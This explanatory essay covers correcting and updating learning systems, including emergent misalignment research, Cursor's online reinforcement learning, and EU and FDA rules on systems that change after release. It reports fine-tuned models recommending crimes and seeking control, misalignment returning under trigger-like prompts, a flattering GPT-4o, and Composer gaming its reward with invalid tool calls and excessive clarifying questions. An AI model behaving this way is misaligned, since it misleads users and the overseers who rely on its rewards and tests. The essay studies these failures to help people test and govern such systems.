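A correction can also change unrelated behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a fairer estimate of how far the problem spread.

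Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and it largely disappeared when the same flawed code was described as being for a security course. So the model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about whoever wrote them, as well as from the code.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause is still contested, partly because each account rests on different models and data. According to one account, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, a general tendency to misbehave fits the training examples better and is more stable than a narrow habit of writing bad code. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and led to the misbehaviour. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned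 answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence of a cause in the models tested, but it may not fully explain the misbehaviour, which varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

Developers can also stop training earlier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided 71% of cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Repairing a model afterwards is harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) pushed a misaligned model's internal activity towards honesty, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

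Corrective training can appear to work completely when the model still misbehaves in situations people don't usually check. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it again misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions.

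A nurse's correction is very different from 6,000 examples of insecure code, and a small network that only chooses routes may have no general tendencies for training to change. These experiments show that testers need to check behavior unrelated to what was taught, but not how often well-meant corrections affect such behavior.

### How to test a correction

Suppose the nurses are about to teach the robot not to cross the ward at night. Before they correct it, the hospital should write down a fixed set of test trips and record what the robot does on each. It can then repeat the trips after the correction, and again after the robot has learned something else.

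| Requirement | Trips to include | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| It holds in similar cases | Another ward at night; a lit ward with sleeping patients | The robot still goes through |
| It leaves other behaviour alone | An empty ward; emergency blood; a choice of lifts | The robot takes detours it didn't take before |
| It survives further training | All the same trips, after the robot has learned a new floor | Crossings or needless detours return |

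A second copy of the robot should get the same amount of training without the correction. If both copies start avoiding the lifts, the correction probably isn't the cause. Betley and colleagues used a model trained on secure code for the same kind of comparison.

Side effects can be rare, so the set has to be large. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs on 1% of unrelated trips, the hospital needs to test about 300 of them. The set should also include situations that resemble those in which the robot learned the bad behaviour, since the repaired GPT-4o failed in that kind of situation.

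The third requirement is easy to skip once a correction has met the other two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests it previously refused. The hospital therefore has to repeat the trips after every update, even one unrelated to wards.

### Is explanation essential?

Retzlaff and colleagues argue that explainability is "critical for the success of real-world RL applications". They want explanations to show trainers how their guidance has changed the policy, help experts inspect it before release, and help users judge whether it is safe.

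In the user studies, people did not always need explanations to predict what a system would do. Popowski and colleagues' participants predicted some complex algorithms well from examples and feedback alone. Explanations can help most when an agent behaves well in training for the wrong reason, as the Breakout agent did, although moving the coin exposed the same kind of fault without any explanation. Many explanations don't help at all. The measures that Retzlaff and colleagues recommend include how closely an explanation matches the model, how compact it is and how relevant users consider it, but not whether it improves their predictions. This is a serious gap, because users' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy in the Pacman study. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies.

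A hospital could test whether an explanation helps nurses predict what the system will do by giving it to half of them and asking all of them to predict the system's behavior on the same unusual trips. If the nurses who received the explanation are more confident but no more accurate, the hospital is better off without the explanation.

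## How is a system kept under control if it learns after release?

A nurse who has learned to predict what the hospital robot will do can rely on those predictions only while the robot stays the same. If it keeps learning after the hospital buys it, last month's test results may no longer apply. Turning off learning would prevent this, but the robot then couldn't learn from the nurse's corrections.

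### Frozen, versioned or continuous

A developer can freeze a model at release, so that nothing people do with it changes its parameters. The developer can also collect feedback, train a new version and check it before it replaces the old one. Or the model can update itself continuously as people use it, without anyone checking each change.

| Arrangement | Who approves a change | How fast a bad change spreads | Can people undo it? |
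|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nobody, because nothing changes | It doesn't, but every copy keeps the faults it had at release | Only by replacing the model |
| Versioned | The developer, before each release | As fast as the developer releases the new version | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Continuous | Nobody approves single changes | At once, to everyone who shares the model | Only if the developer has saved a copy from before the fault |

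Freezing the robot's learning at release keeps its test results valid as long as the hospital stays the same. If a sleep clinic opens beside the pharmacy, the frozen robot will keep driving past it every night, however often the nurses correct it. If the robot is updated only through checked versions, a nurse's correction has to wait for the next release, and the developer may leave it out. If the robot is updated continuously, the correction may take effect the same night, but a colleague's mistaken button press can change the robot just as quickly.

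Microsoft's chatbot Tay became the standard warning about letting a system learn from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Learning was not the whole cause, because some of these messages only repeated what a user had told Tay to say. Microsoft could stop Tay, but until it did, users had a good deal of control over what it posted.

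### Retraining on what users do

Some current products come close to continuous updating by releasing new versions several times a day. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two of them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these choices become a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

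0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This lets the developers directly control how readily the model interrupts people, though the actual reward also depends on things like the suggestion's size.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. The training method requires this speed because its formula is valid only for data from the model it is updating, so Cursor needs new user reactions after each update. By contrast, GitHub describes improving its own model for suggesting edits through a handful of major updates after launch.

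The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. With the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions would have hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a version that served everyone for two hours would handle about 33 million. A bad version could affect many people before anyone at Cursor read a complaint.

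Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, the new model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays by 10.3%. These results come from real users at work, but the report doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable such small gains are.

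Composer also found two ways to exploit its reward. One involved tool calls, the correctly formed instructions it has to issue to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1 and the chance of success was 20%. A real attempt would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

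In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This looked like good behaviour, since users do want questions when a request is unclear, but the reward never made asking too often worse than editing. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward before Composer could stop editing almost entirely. A system that often defers to people may therefore have learned only that deferring avoids penalties.

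Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's exploits are more likely to be caught among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will object. Each exploit then works like a bug report. This is plausible when users can see the fault and dislike it. But the reward goes up if users like the fault, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. It also goes up if they don't notice the fault, and a programmer may keep an edit for months without realizing that it contains a security flaw.

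### A controlled update, step by step

Suppose a company retrains its delivery robots on feedback from many hospitals. A careful update has seven steps, and each can catch a different kind of failure:

1. **Collect the feedback**, along with the situation, the robot's version and the person who gave it. If a fault appears later, the company can trace it to its source.
2. **Filter it.** This can remove accidental presses, duplicates and deliberate sabotage, such as 500 thumbs-downs from one bored visitor. The company also has to look at what the filter discards, since Composer's first exploit depended on discarded examples.
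3. **Train a copy** while the old version keeps working. If training fails, no patient meets the result.
4. **Test it against fixed cases**, including the trips that earlier corrections were about. This catches forgotten corrections and side effects, provided somebody thought of including them.
5. **Release it to a few users.** Real wards contain people and obstacles that the test cases leave out.
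6. **Watch it.** Some faults develop slowly or show up only in totals, like Composer's falling share of edits.
7. **Roll back** to the old version if something is wrong. This limits the harm from any fault that the earlier steps missed.

How well the fifth step works depends on the measure the company uses to judge the trial. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a loop for coding assistants in which developers release a new model if users accept more of its suggestions than the old model's. This catches an update that taught the model nothing useful. But as in the GPT-4o trial, users' approval isn't an independent check, because the training rewards it. The company needs at least one measure that the training didn't use, such as patient complaints.

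A small trial can also end too soon to reveal a rare fault. If five hospital robots each make 40 trips a day, the company needs about 15 days, or 3,000 trips, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on one trip in 1,000. Cursor's Tab receives 3,000 requests in less than a second, so Cursor's speed is a poor guide for a hospital. Even Cursor's volume of requests doesn't help detect harm that takes months to appear.

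Rolling a model back to an earlier version doesn't undo harm it has already caused, such as a patient's lost sleep or a deleted file. It also removes every correction the model has learned since that version, including the good ones, so the company has to store the feedback separately and train on it again. If that feedback includes corrections people gave because of the fault that prompted the rollback, the next version may learn the fault again.

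### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely, for instance with a stop button. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. These duties let people stop a system or reject a particular decision, but they don't require the system to decide differently next time, so a nurse might have to override the same mistake every night.

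Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness of over-reliance falls on the developer, although over-reliance arises where people use the system. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied on a system too much often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not help much either, since a supervisor who knows that attention fades can still stop paying attention.

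Article 15 deals with feedback loops. Suppose two wards have equally sick patients, but a monitoring system checks one of them twice as often and so finds twice as many problems there. If the system learns from these records, it will rate that ward as more dangerous and check it even more. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that go on learning must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible. Where appropriate, they must also guard against data poisoning, in which outsiders manipulate the training data. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear how it applies to ordinary users who give misleading feedback through the developer's own buttons.

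According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Changes a system makes as it keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. For example, the developer's plan might allow a patient monitor to move its alarm thresholds by up to 10%, as long as it still catches 95% of emergencies in a fixed test. The monitor could then learn within those limits without a new assessment, but a 20% change would fall outside the plan.

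How much control this provides depends on who checks the plan and how narrow it is. For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, developers assess their own systems without an outside body. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think-tank project that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, notes that developers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. With a very broad plan, developers would avoid later checks, and a hospital would learn little about how the system might change.

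Even a narrow plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set its alarms afterwards. An update within the first program's plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If some of them now get lower scores, the second program will monitor them less closely, although nobody has changed that program or tested it with the new scores. CERRE also finds it unclear whether trying an updated model on selected users counts as exempt testing or as real-world testing, which isn't exempt. When CERRE wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modifications.

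### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of this is not yet binding. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 15. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The postponement doesn't name Article 43, which is in another part of the Act. But Article 43 can have little effect until the postponed requirements apply, because a conformity assessment checks a system against those requirements.

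High-risk systems already in use on those dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a system just before the deadline and avoid the rules for years by not changing its design. The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which Articles 14, 15 and 43 don't directly apply. The hospital's delivery robot would probably count as machinery, so the law on machinery would govern it instead.

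### Plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

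Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain a heart monitor every six months. Its plan could name the kind of data it will use and require each version to detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed set of recordings. The FDA approves these limits once, and the manufacturer decides whether each new version meets them. A public authority therefore reviews the limits before the learning starts, which the AI Act doesn't require for systems that developers assess themselves. But if the recordings include too few children, every version may pass even as the monitor gets worse for children.

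### Is there evidence that the rules work?

There can't be much evidence yet on the European rules, since the main duties don't apply until the end of 2027. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues criticise the rules' design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They argue that the Act relies on older product laws that don't adequately consider the risks specific to AI, and they question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all.

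The American plans are in use, and the FDA's guidance describes what a good plan should contain, but it doesn't show whether devices with plans have fewer harmful updates than devices without them. To find out, regulators could record how many updates manufacturers had to withdraw, how long each fault went unnoticed and whether each faulty update had stayed within its plan. If most harmful updates had stayed within their plans, the plans' limits would be too loose or set on the wrong measures.

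Neither set of rules applies to the products that change fastest. A coding assistant isn't a medical device, and the AI Act doesn't list ordinary programming as a high-risk purpose. Cursor therefore decides for itself which tests its Composer model must pass every five hours.
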